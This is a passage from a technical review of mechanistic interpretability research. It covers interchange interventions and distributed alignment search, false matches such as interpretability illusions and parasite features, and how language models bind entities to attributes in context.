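log [(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4)] = log 6 ≈ 1.8

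*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar odds score to compare single directions found by DAS. Such scores can detect weak effects, but a high score does not guarantee that the model's answer changes.

### Which variables the methods find

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares methods on the same models and tasks. One part scores circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. The other uses IIA to score attempts to locate variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both parts from an open competition.

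The variables come from three kinds of task. For facts about cities, taken from RAVEL, a method has to isolate one attribute. Giving Paris the country of Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan but not change which language it associates with Paris. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. Copying a carry of 1 into 13 + 25 should change the answer from 38 to 48. For multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, the variables are the position of the right option and the answer.

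The table shows the IIA for Llama 3.1 8B at each method's best layer. For "neurons" and "autoencoder features", a trained mask selected which ones to swap. The last column shows the better score of two new non-linear versions of DAS.

| Variable | Whole activation | Neurons | Autoencoder features | DAS | Non-linear DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 62% | 80% | 72% | 83% | 89% |
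| City's country | 53% | 59% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| City's language | 57% | 64% | 57% | 70% | 79% |
| Carry | 45% | 58% | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| Position of the right option | 68% | 73% | 65% | 91% | 94% |
| Answer | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

DAS scored perfectly on the answer, but swapping the whole activation works just as well. The perfect scores therefore show that one layer carries the answer, but not that DAS has separated it from anything else. The result for the position of the right option is more impressive, because DAS scored 23 points higher than swapping the whole activation. DAS also did well on continents, but less well on countries and languages.

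The methods failed most clearly on the carry, where DAS reached 65% in Llama and only 35% in Google's Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, swapping the whole activation did equally well. These models may add numbers without computing a separate carry, or they may represent it in a form that these methods cannot isolate.

Autoencoder features did surprisingly badly. Across the six variables in Llama and Gemma, they never beat ordinary neurons by more than one point at the best layer, and they often did worse. DAS has an advantage over autoencoders because it learns its directions from examples of the variable. But this doesn't fully explain the result, since the neurons weren't chosen for any particular variable either. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) found that another unsupervised method, which describes the local geometry of different regions of activation space, consistently beat the unsupervised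 baselines on the city and multiple-choice tasks and often came close to supervised methods.

The non-linear versions of DAS raised the score for countries from 64% to 79% but did not improve the score for the carry. Both pass the rotated activations through a non-linear function during training, and one adds a small neural network. Arad and colleagues warn that the added flexibility could let the method learn the variable instead of finding it in Llama. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) supports this concern with a proof that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps allow any network to match any algorithm perfectly.

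## When a swap works for the wrong reason

Even without a flexible map, a swap can give the predicted answer for the wrong reason, sometimes by replacing only a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

### A swap that opens its own pathway

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

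h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also contains x, but it is disconnected, so the output does not depend on it. The second unit is dormant, which means it could change the output but is always 0.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third unit correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between the first two units, has the same effect. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding that part to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected, activates the second, which is normally dormant. From the output alone, we would conclude that v carries x, although neither the first nor the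 second unit affects the output in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this record to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. It processes each token separately and seemed to contribute almost nothing. It computes 3,072 numbers, and a matrix then reduces them to the 768 entries of the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later.

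The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the order of the names, once in this feed-forward layer and once in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100% the model favors neither name on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name, which was the aim of the swaps. In the residual stream, "connected" means readable by the three main copying heads.

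| What the researchers swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps work. In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part removes most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Memorisation cannot explain the effect, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which contain no learned information about names.

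The layer might still contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out for any single layer. But they argue that almost every feed-forward layer between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it should contain a similar direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the computation.

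The illusion also affects research on where models store facts. The researchers used similar directions in the larger GPT-2 XL to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They showed that such swaps are closely related to a popular fact-editing method that makes a small change to one layer's weights. This may explain why the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

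### Is the disconnected part a problem?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a direction can have a disconnected part and still be faithful to how the network works.

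They illustrate this with the third unit of the toy network, which both sides treat as genuine. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The test that counted against the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 would therefore also reject this unit.

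This calculation leaves the connected part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as swaps along a direction normally require, the output rises to the full 5. But the same is true of the illusory direction v, so the test cannot distinguish the two with or without rescaling. This is because the toy network has a single output and therefore only one connected direction. The feed-forward layer in GPT-2 has hundreds, so the test is more informative there. Makelov and colleagues also note that the roles in the toy network are arbitrary, since rotating its hidden layer would make v the genuine direction.

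Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They read this as a failure to find the variable, and they warn that measuring the percentage of a preference removed can mislead. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, it loses half of its preference but gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer.

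The criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer, because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The result shows only that some direction makes the model return the source's answer.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. Both find the order of the names in the residual stream and hardly any sign of it in the feed-forward layer. Wu and colleagues are right that having a disconnected part is not enough reason to dismiss a direction. Swapping the whole feed-forward layer did nothing useful, which is better evidence against the direction found there.

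*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns that comparison into a general check. It proves that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose the source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two entries, so it rises fastest in the direction (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.21, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.21. The halfway swap raises the output more than the whole swap only because it leaves out the perpendicular part. If the output instead equals the second entry, swapping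 the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) still raises the output by 0.5, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, it typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. In one small model, swapping a learned direction in the last activation before the output changed the verdict on film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire review did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess at this last activation disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than to produce the largest possible effect. So a learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation has not necessarily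 isolated the variable more cleanly.

This check works only when the swap should produce the source's own answer. In the earlier addition example, swapping a + b from 4 + 5 + 6 into 1 + 2 + 3 should give 12, while swapping everything gives 15. In cases like this, a good subspace should match the algorithm better than the whole activation does.

### Any network, any algorithm

Linear maps at least limit what a search can invent. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that any network can match any algorithm applies when there is no such limit. It makes five assumptions:

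- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign separate ones to each variable in the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the alignment map can act as a lookup table. A swap mixes information from the base and the source. Because every activation identifies its input, the map can assign each mixture to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The fifth assumption is necessary because an unedited activation passes through the map and back unchanged, so the network's ordinary answers must already be right.

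The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small invertible neural networks as maps. Their first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched. With rotations, the variables for the two pairs seemed to fade by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. Non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect match in all three layers, so where the variables seemed to be depended on the choice of map. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even when the network being studied was untrained.

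The next experiments tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task with two names. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order both times or in reverse order. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn the task. Non-linear maps could still align them with the algorithm, but less accurately than they aligned larger models. For models with random weights, the maps scored 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. The scores of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

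These experiments go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption rules out models that can't do the task. A random network contains no method for choosing the right name, so the method must have come from the map. But the maps could not fit every algorithm. A rival algorithm for the pairs task, which stores only the first object, stayed at about 50%, probably because the maps were too small. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly, which suggests that it had memorised much of what it needed.

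Researchers who edit a network to find its variables face the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network represents in some other way, but once they allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how flexible is too flexible. Researchers who train probes face the same choice.

### When gender controls the verb

A year later, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce false matches, even from directions that the network uses. This kind of false match requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. They call the result a parasite feature if the alignment map connects the two directions but the network normally does not.

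Suppose a language model's activations have only two entries. The first is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model uses "is" or "are" accordingly. "The man next to the counter" is then (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" is (1, −1), and the model continues both with "is". An invertible linear map allows swaps of the form

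new activation = base + (r · (source − base)) × w

where r is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between the inputs, and w is the direction in which it changes the base. The only condition is that r · w = 1. With a rotation, r and w have to be the same, but a general linear map can use r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping from the woman to the man then gives

(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

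and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender determines the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender in this way.

The main theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions that guarantee such a map exists. The two groups must be clearly separate along the first direction, and activations far enough along the second must reliably produce the desired output. The inputs within each group must also be similar enough that the map can amplify the difference between groups until it changes the output, without amplifying the small differences within a group enough to change it. Under these conditions, one linear map makes every swap between the groups work and every swap within a group leave the output unchanged. The network itself doesn't have to connect the two directions.

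A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which a rotation is enough. Since a rotation cannot amplify anything, the groups must already be far apart.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control whether the verb is singular or plural in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. On new sentences, the swaps strongly changed the odds of each verb form, and more than swaps with a plain rotation did. In GPT-2 Medium, however, a rotation worked just as well. At the best layer, it typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by more than 12. Restricting the search to rotations therefore does not always prevent such results.

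### The carry that was probably not there

A swap that works for the wrong reason is more likely to mislead when the hypothesis is plausible. Nobody would believe that an English speaker, or a good language model, chooses "are" because the subject is a woman, but it is plausible that a model computes the carry in two-digit addition. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, DAS had reached only 65% on the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Sutter and colleagues tried again with their slightly more flexible map.

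In the example, the base is 27 + 64, which requires a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. Copying "no carry" into the base should lower the tens digit by one, changing the answer from 91 to 81. With the new map, swaps at layer 20 reliably had this effect. On its own, this result would look like the discovery of a carry variable that rotations had missed.

To find out what the map had done, the researchers moved the activations of randomly chosen problems to points all over the plane formed by its two transformed coordinates, and plotted how the answers changed. They made the same kind of plot for a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural in subject–verb agreement. In that plot, subjects lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

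In the map for addition, by contrast, problems with and without a carry formed two separate clusters, but both were in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay on either side and contained no real problems. Moving a problem from the no-carry cluster to the carry cluster therefore did not add 10. The swaps worked only because they replaced one coordinate and kept the other, which moved the activation to one of the empty regions. Likewise, if we swap both entries in the gender example, the man's activation becomes (1, −1) and the verb stays singular.

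The researchers also tested whether Llama needs this plane to add. Normally it solved 99.1% of the problems. After they removed the plane from its activations, it solved 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The loss was slightly larger than for most random planes, but it would have been much larger if addition depended on this plane.

The ablation is strong but not conclusive evidence, because when researchers disable one component, others that are normally inactive sometimes compensate. Llama might also store the carry in more than one place. Together, the two tests make it very likely that these swaps work through a parasite, but Llama may still have a real carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form.

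### More than one algorithm can fit

Even a genuine match may not be unique. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, found that several algorithms can fit the same network, a problem called non-identifiability. The three-unit network is a small example. Wu and colleagues compare it to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Swapping along either the third unit or v passes every test based only on the output.

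It is often harmless for more than one algorithm to fit, because one is a more detailed version of another. In the earlier experiment on Alpaca, a single variable for "above the lower limit" fitted well, and so did a pair of variables for the two limits. It matters more when the algorithms give different outputs on untested inputs. Even if only one algorithm fits, the match could still depend on an unrelated pair of directions.

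### Activations that never occur

Many false matches depend on activations that the network never produces by itself. In the three-unit network, the first and third units are always equal and the second is always 0, but the swap along v produced (3, 2, 1). In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, the output normally depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the swap, it depended strongly on the order, and in the opposite direction.

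*Parasite Features* describes a distinction by Grant and colleagues (2025) between harmless and harmful edits that produce unusual activations. An edit is harmless if it moves the activation only in directions that later layers ignore, and harmful if the unusual activation sets off a computation that the network would not otherwise perform.

Checking whether an edited activation looks normal would expose the three-unit illusion but can miss a parasite. In the gender example, the swap produced (1, 1), which is exactly the activation for "The women next to the counter", but the model would not normally produce it for a sentence about one man.

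### What each check can catch

No single check rules out all these errors, but they have different blind spots.

| Check | What it can expose | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations | Maps that solve the task themselves | Illusions and some parasites pass, and real non-linear variables go unnoticed |
| Test on new words or tasks | Memorised training examples | Parasites can work on new words |
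| Swap the whole activation | Effects that the rest of the activation normally cancels | Uninformative if the swap should not give the source's answer |
| Remove the subspace | Subspaces the network does not need | Other components may compensate |
| Try a nonsensical algorithm | Maps flexible enough to fit false hypotheses | A parasite may fit one hypothesis but not another |

A further experiment in *Parasite Features* shows why testing a swap on new words is not enough to establish that it works for the right reason. The researchers asked Llama for the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. The training sentences used words such as "movie" and "dinner", and the test sentences used different nouns and adjectives. Swapping in the topic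 of a sentence about a breakfast was supposed to make "negative" more likely, even though both sentences were full of praise. Across the test pairs, such swaps made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

Testing on a different task is more demanding. The rotations for Alpaca still worked when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Researchers can also look for evidence that doesn't come from swaps. Makelov and colleagues trusted their direction in the residual stream partly because the attention heads known to record the order of the names wrote to it, and because it closely resembled the direction the copying heads were most sensitive to. They recommend searching the residual stream because everything that earlier layers add at a token has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass a swap made in a feed-forward layer.

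Testing nonsensical hypotheses serves the same purpose as control tasks for probes. In the addition experiment, the researchers kept the same two groups of problems, with and without a carry, but trained the map to change the answer by other amounts. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number from 1 to 9. A carry wouldn't explain adding 7 to a sum, so the map's success in adding 10 is hardly evidence of a carry variable. The result would have been much more convincing if the map had worked for 10 but failed for 7.

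## How language models bind entities to attributes

Suppose a language model reads "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. What does Pete love?" It cannot have learned the answer in training, because these facts hold only in this text. It has to link each person to a food as it reads and keep those links in its activations. Since 2023, researchers have studied how models do this by swapping activations. Their account has changed several times, mostly because new experiments ruled out hypotheses that fit the earlier results.

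### A shared tag for each pair

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that models use matching tags, which they call binding IDs, as in the earlier example of the black cat and the white dog. "Pete" and "jam" would share a tag, so the model could answer the question by finding the food whose tag matches Pete's.

The researchers tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, using short texts about where two people live. One text might put Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at a country's name with those from another text and kept the activations at the other names fixed. The model then placed the person in the new country's capital. In another, they changed the position information that the model uses when it reads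 earlier tokens, as if the two people, or the two countries, had traded places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not pairing people with countries by the positions of their tokens.

The simplest form such a tag could take is a vector added to the word's own:

activation at "Pete" ≈ Pete + tag for person 2

activation at "jam" ≈ jam + tag for food 2

The two tags can be different vectors, as long as later layers match them. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the first item and subtracting it from the second exchanges their tags without changing the words. In our example, exchanging the tags on "pie" and "jam" should make the model answer that Pete loves pie. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

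| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

The most informative result came from exchanging both, where the second edit undid the effect of the first because the tags matched again. If the edits had simply damaged the activations, two should have done more harm than one.

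The tags also worked outside the task they came from. In texts with three people, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from texts about coloured shapes. The model was then right 71% of the time, compared with 31% for random vectors. Tags from a task with short biographies did worse, at 47%. Every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, but a model solved one question-answering task by a different mechanism.

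### Tags that follow the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that these tags largely record the order in which things are mentioned, rather than being arbitrary labels. They gave Llama 2 7B texts that put seven items in labelled boxes. One text began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". In layer 8, the activations at the boxes' labels were ordered along one direction by when the text mentioned each box.

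Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and two steps made it answer "map". But in one text, a third step gave "map" again, because each place in the order covers a range of values. Dai and colleagues call this information about order an ordering ID. In our example, "Pete" and "jam" would both have the ordering ID for "second".

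This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position hardly matters, because they moved the tokens after the model had computed their activations, including their tags. A token tagged "second" keeps that tag wherever it moves. Order would also explain why the same tags work in different tasks and why a linear method can find them, since the same direction can represent "second" in every text.

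### Looking back for the answer

A tag is useful only if later layers can compare it with other tags. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how this happens in Llama 3 70B. The model copies an ordering ID to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside information that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model has to answer. Attention compares pointers with addresses, and where they match, it brings the stored information forward. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. Their account has two of them, which in our example would work as follows:

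1. At "jam", the model stores the address "second person" beside the information "second food".
2. When the question mentions Pete, the model retrieves his place in the order and brings "second person" to the final token as a pointer.
3. The pointer matches the address at "jam", and the final token receives "second food".
4. "Second food" then serves as a new pointer, which leads back to "jam" and fetches the word itself.

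The researchers tested this with interchange interventions on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In the first story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was "coffee". In the second, the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activation at the final token from the second story into the first. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activation contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A pointer to the first drink explains this, because it leads to tea in the second story and to beer in the first. Neither damage to the activation nor a copied answer would consistently produce "beer".

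Further swaps showed where the earlier steps occurred. In layers 20 to 34, the character and container tokens carried their places in the order, and the drink tokens carried the addresses in layers 33 to 38.

Some stories also stated whether one character could see what the other was doing. For these stories, the model seemed to use another lookback, between the sentence about seeing and the question. To make the model treat a character as aware of the other's drink, the researchers copied activations from a version in which the character could see it. Between layers 24 and 31, this worked when they copied activations for both the sentence about seeing and the question and answer tokens, but not when they copied either set alone. We would expect this if one set held the address and the other the pointer, since replacing only one would leave the two mismatched.

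### Three ways to find the answer

With two drinks to choose from, "first" and "second" are enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked what happens in longer lists. By the time a model has read "What does Pete love?", its final token could carry at least three kinds of information that all lead to "jam":

- positional: the answer is in the second pair
- lexical: the answer is in the pair that contains "Pete"
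- reflexive: the answer is at the token "jam" itself

The reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer's token, which the model must still follow to retrieve the answer. The pointer is useful when the answer comes before the word used to look it up. Suppose the question "Who loves jam?" follows the sentence "Pete loves jam." Each activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the activation at "Pete" cannot contain "jam" for a later token to search for. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Pete" forward to the first "jam", where the question's tokens can retrieve it.

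In an ordinary run the three signals agree, so the researchers designed pairs of texts that make them disagree.

| | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They copied the activation at the final token from the other text into the original. If that activation carries "second pair", the model should answer "jam", because Joe and jam are the second pair in the original. If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the copied activation carries nothing relevant, the answer should remain "tea".

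The model would also answer "pie" if the activation already contained the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the other text with "cod", which did not occur in the original. At the layer they had used for the swaps, the model did not answer "cod". We would expect this if the activation held a pointer, because the original text had no "cod" to point to. One layer later the model did answer "cod", so it had retrieved the word by then.

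The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, some with three items per group, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. In Gemma 2 2B, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the indicated one, which suggests that the signal gave only a rough position there. The other two signals were more precise. The lexical one mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive one when it was the first.

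The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks in the study.

To check whether the three signals were enough to explain the answers, they combined them in a formula. If the positional signal points to group p, the lexical signal to group l and the reflexive signal to group r, the score for the answer in group i is

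score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, so groups near p also get some of the score. Its width σ depends on p and is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each add to the score of only one group. The weights w determine how much each signal counts, and the lexical and reflexive weights also depend on the group.

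The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma's answers after swaps and tested it on combinations of p, l and r that they had left out. The predicted and actual probability distributions were 95% similar on average, which is different from predicting 95% of individual answers correctly. A formula that assigned all the probability to the group indicated by the positional signal scored 44%, less than the 50% for treating every group as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a single spike lowered the full formula's score to 85%.

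The earlier account was therefore incomplete, but the tests behind it could hardly have shown this. Feng and Steinhardt, and Prakash and colleagues, had used lists of two or three entities or groups, which have at most one middle item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the length from 3 to 20 groups, the positional signal gradually weakened in the middle. A nearly perfect score on short lists did not rule out further mechanisms that matter more in longer ones.

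Inserting filler sentences between the groups also changed the balance. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal was weaker, and the positional signal was so blurred that it was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### From the first fact to the second

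If models use "second" as a pointer, it might have the same direction in every text. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested this by asking two questions about the same text, such as what Ann loves and what Pete loves, and subtracting one final-token activation from the other. Averaging the result over many texts removes most of what is specific to the names and foods:

v = average of (activation for question about fact 2 − activation for question about fact 1)

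Zhou calls v an ordinal vector. Suppose a new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". If v means "go from the first fact to the second", adding it to the question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". Zhou tried this with lists of four facts, using a separate vector for each of the twelve possible changes from one fact to another.

| Edit at the final token | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
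|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other texts | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
| Activation for the intended question in the same text | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row shows how well the best possible edit at this token would work. The ordinal vector works nearly as well in Qwen but much less well in Llama. Even the weaker result is remarkable, because the vector was made from other names and foods, and with four facts the model cannot choose the right one just by avoiding the original answer.

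Zhou also tested whether the model counts names or facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the final-token activation was closer to the average for the person's fact than to the average for their place among the names in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in the other two models. On such texts, ordinal vectors chosen by the order of the facts produced the intended answer 65.3% of the time in Qwen, while vectors chosen by the order of the names never did. When filler separated the facts, Qwen also followed their order much more than their distance in tokens.

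Zhou's experiments show that the positional signal works in new texts, but not how much models rely on it when names are also available. Each new list had its own names and foods, so a lexical or reflexive pointer from another text would have had nothing to match. Under similar conditions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their models relied on position alone.

The other signals may explain some of the failures. Adding an ordinal vector leaves in place whatever the activation already contains about Petra and buckwheat, which could lead the model back to its original answer. Replacing the whole activation with one from another text removes this information. On one set of prompts, replacement led to the intended fact in 80.9% of cases in Qwen, 72.0% in Gemma and 51.3% in Llama, compared with 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8% for adding the ordinal vector. The ordinal vector may also have done worse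 because averaging removed details that the models need.

Zhou's geometry may explain the blurring in longer lists. In lists of up to eight facts, the activations for later places were closer together, and the closer a place's activations were to those of its nearest neighbour, the less often an ordinal vector reached that place.

### A grid of people and relations

When a text gives several facts about each person, a single number is not enough to find the right one. For example, in "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin," a model must use both the person and the relation to find Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that the activations at the place names form something like a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the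 relation linking that person to the place. Positions along both directions follow the order in which the text introduces the people and the relations.

| | First relation (comes from) | Second relation (lives in) |
|---|---|---|
| First person (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

The researchers found these directions with a regression that predicted the two numbers from activations in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B. They obtained similar results with Qwen3 8B. A few directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. As a control, the researchers also fitted the regression to random labels.

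To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The example indicates the relation without naming it, so the model cannot find the answer by matching the wording alone. When they moved the activation at the example one column along the grid, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the next column rose. For instance, if the example were "Sean to Phoenix", the move should favour Berlin over Austin. Strongly disturbing the activations within the grid's directions sharply lowered accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

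When a text lists each person's facts in the same order, a grid could appear even if the model only counted positions within each sentence. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the facts about later people. The two numbers remained predictable, and directions fitted to shuffled texts worked fairly well on the originals, and vice versa. The numbers were also predictable in 13 other text patterns, including some in which different people had different relations. However, relations with similar meanings had similar activations, so the second direction does not simply count relations.

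The evidence for a common grid across subjects is weaker. Directions from texts about one subject, such as cities, often predicted the numbers poorly in texts about another. The fit improved after Dai and colleagues shifted the activations, but they calculated a separate shift for each cell of the grid, using activations whose cells they already knew. Moving each cell's average to where it belongs would improve the fit even if the two grids had little in common. The texts were also artificial, and the researchers did not study how the model builds the grid.

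### One process at several tokens

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different tokens and layers.

| Study | Tokens studied | Layers | What the tokens carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | People and countries in the text | All layers together | Matching tags |
| Dai and colleagues, 2024 | Box labels in the query | 8 in Llama 2 7B | Place in the order |
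| Prakash and colleagues | Drinks in the text | 33–38 in Llama 3 70B | Addresses |
| Prakash and colleagues | Final token | 34–52 in Llama 3 70B | A pointer to the answer |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Final token | 16–18 in Gemma 2 2B | Positional, lexical and reflexive signals |
| Zhou | Final token | 20 in Qwen, 22 in Gemma, 15 in Llama | Place of the fact |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | Attributes in the text | 15 in Llama 3 8B | Person and relation |

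In our example, "jam" would carry the tags that let the model find it, and the final token would carry whatever the model uses to find it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide the best evidence that these are parts of one process. Gemma answered 98% of questions correctly, but only 37% when the researchers stopped the final token from reading the name in the question, and 8% when they also stopped it from reading the token after that name. The final token therefore gets most of its information about what to look for through the question. All three signals were also present at the entities' own tokens in the text.

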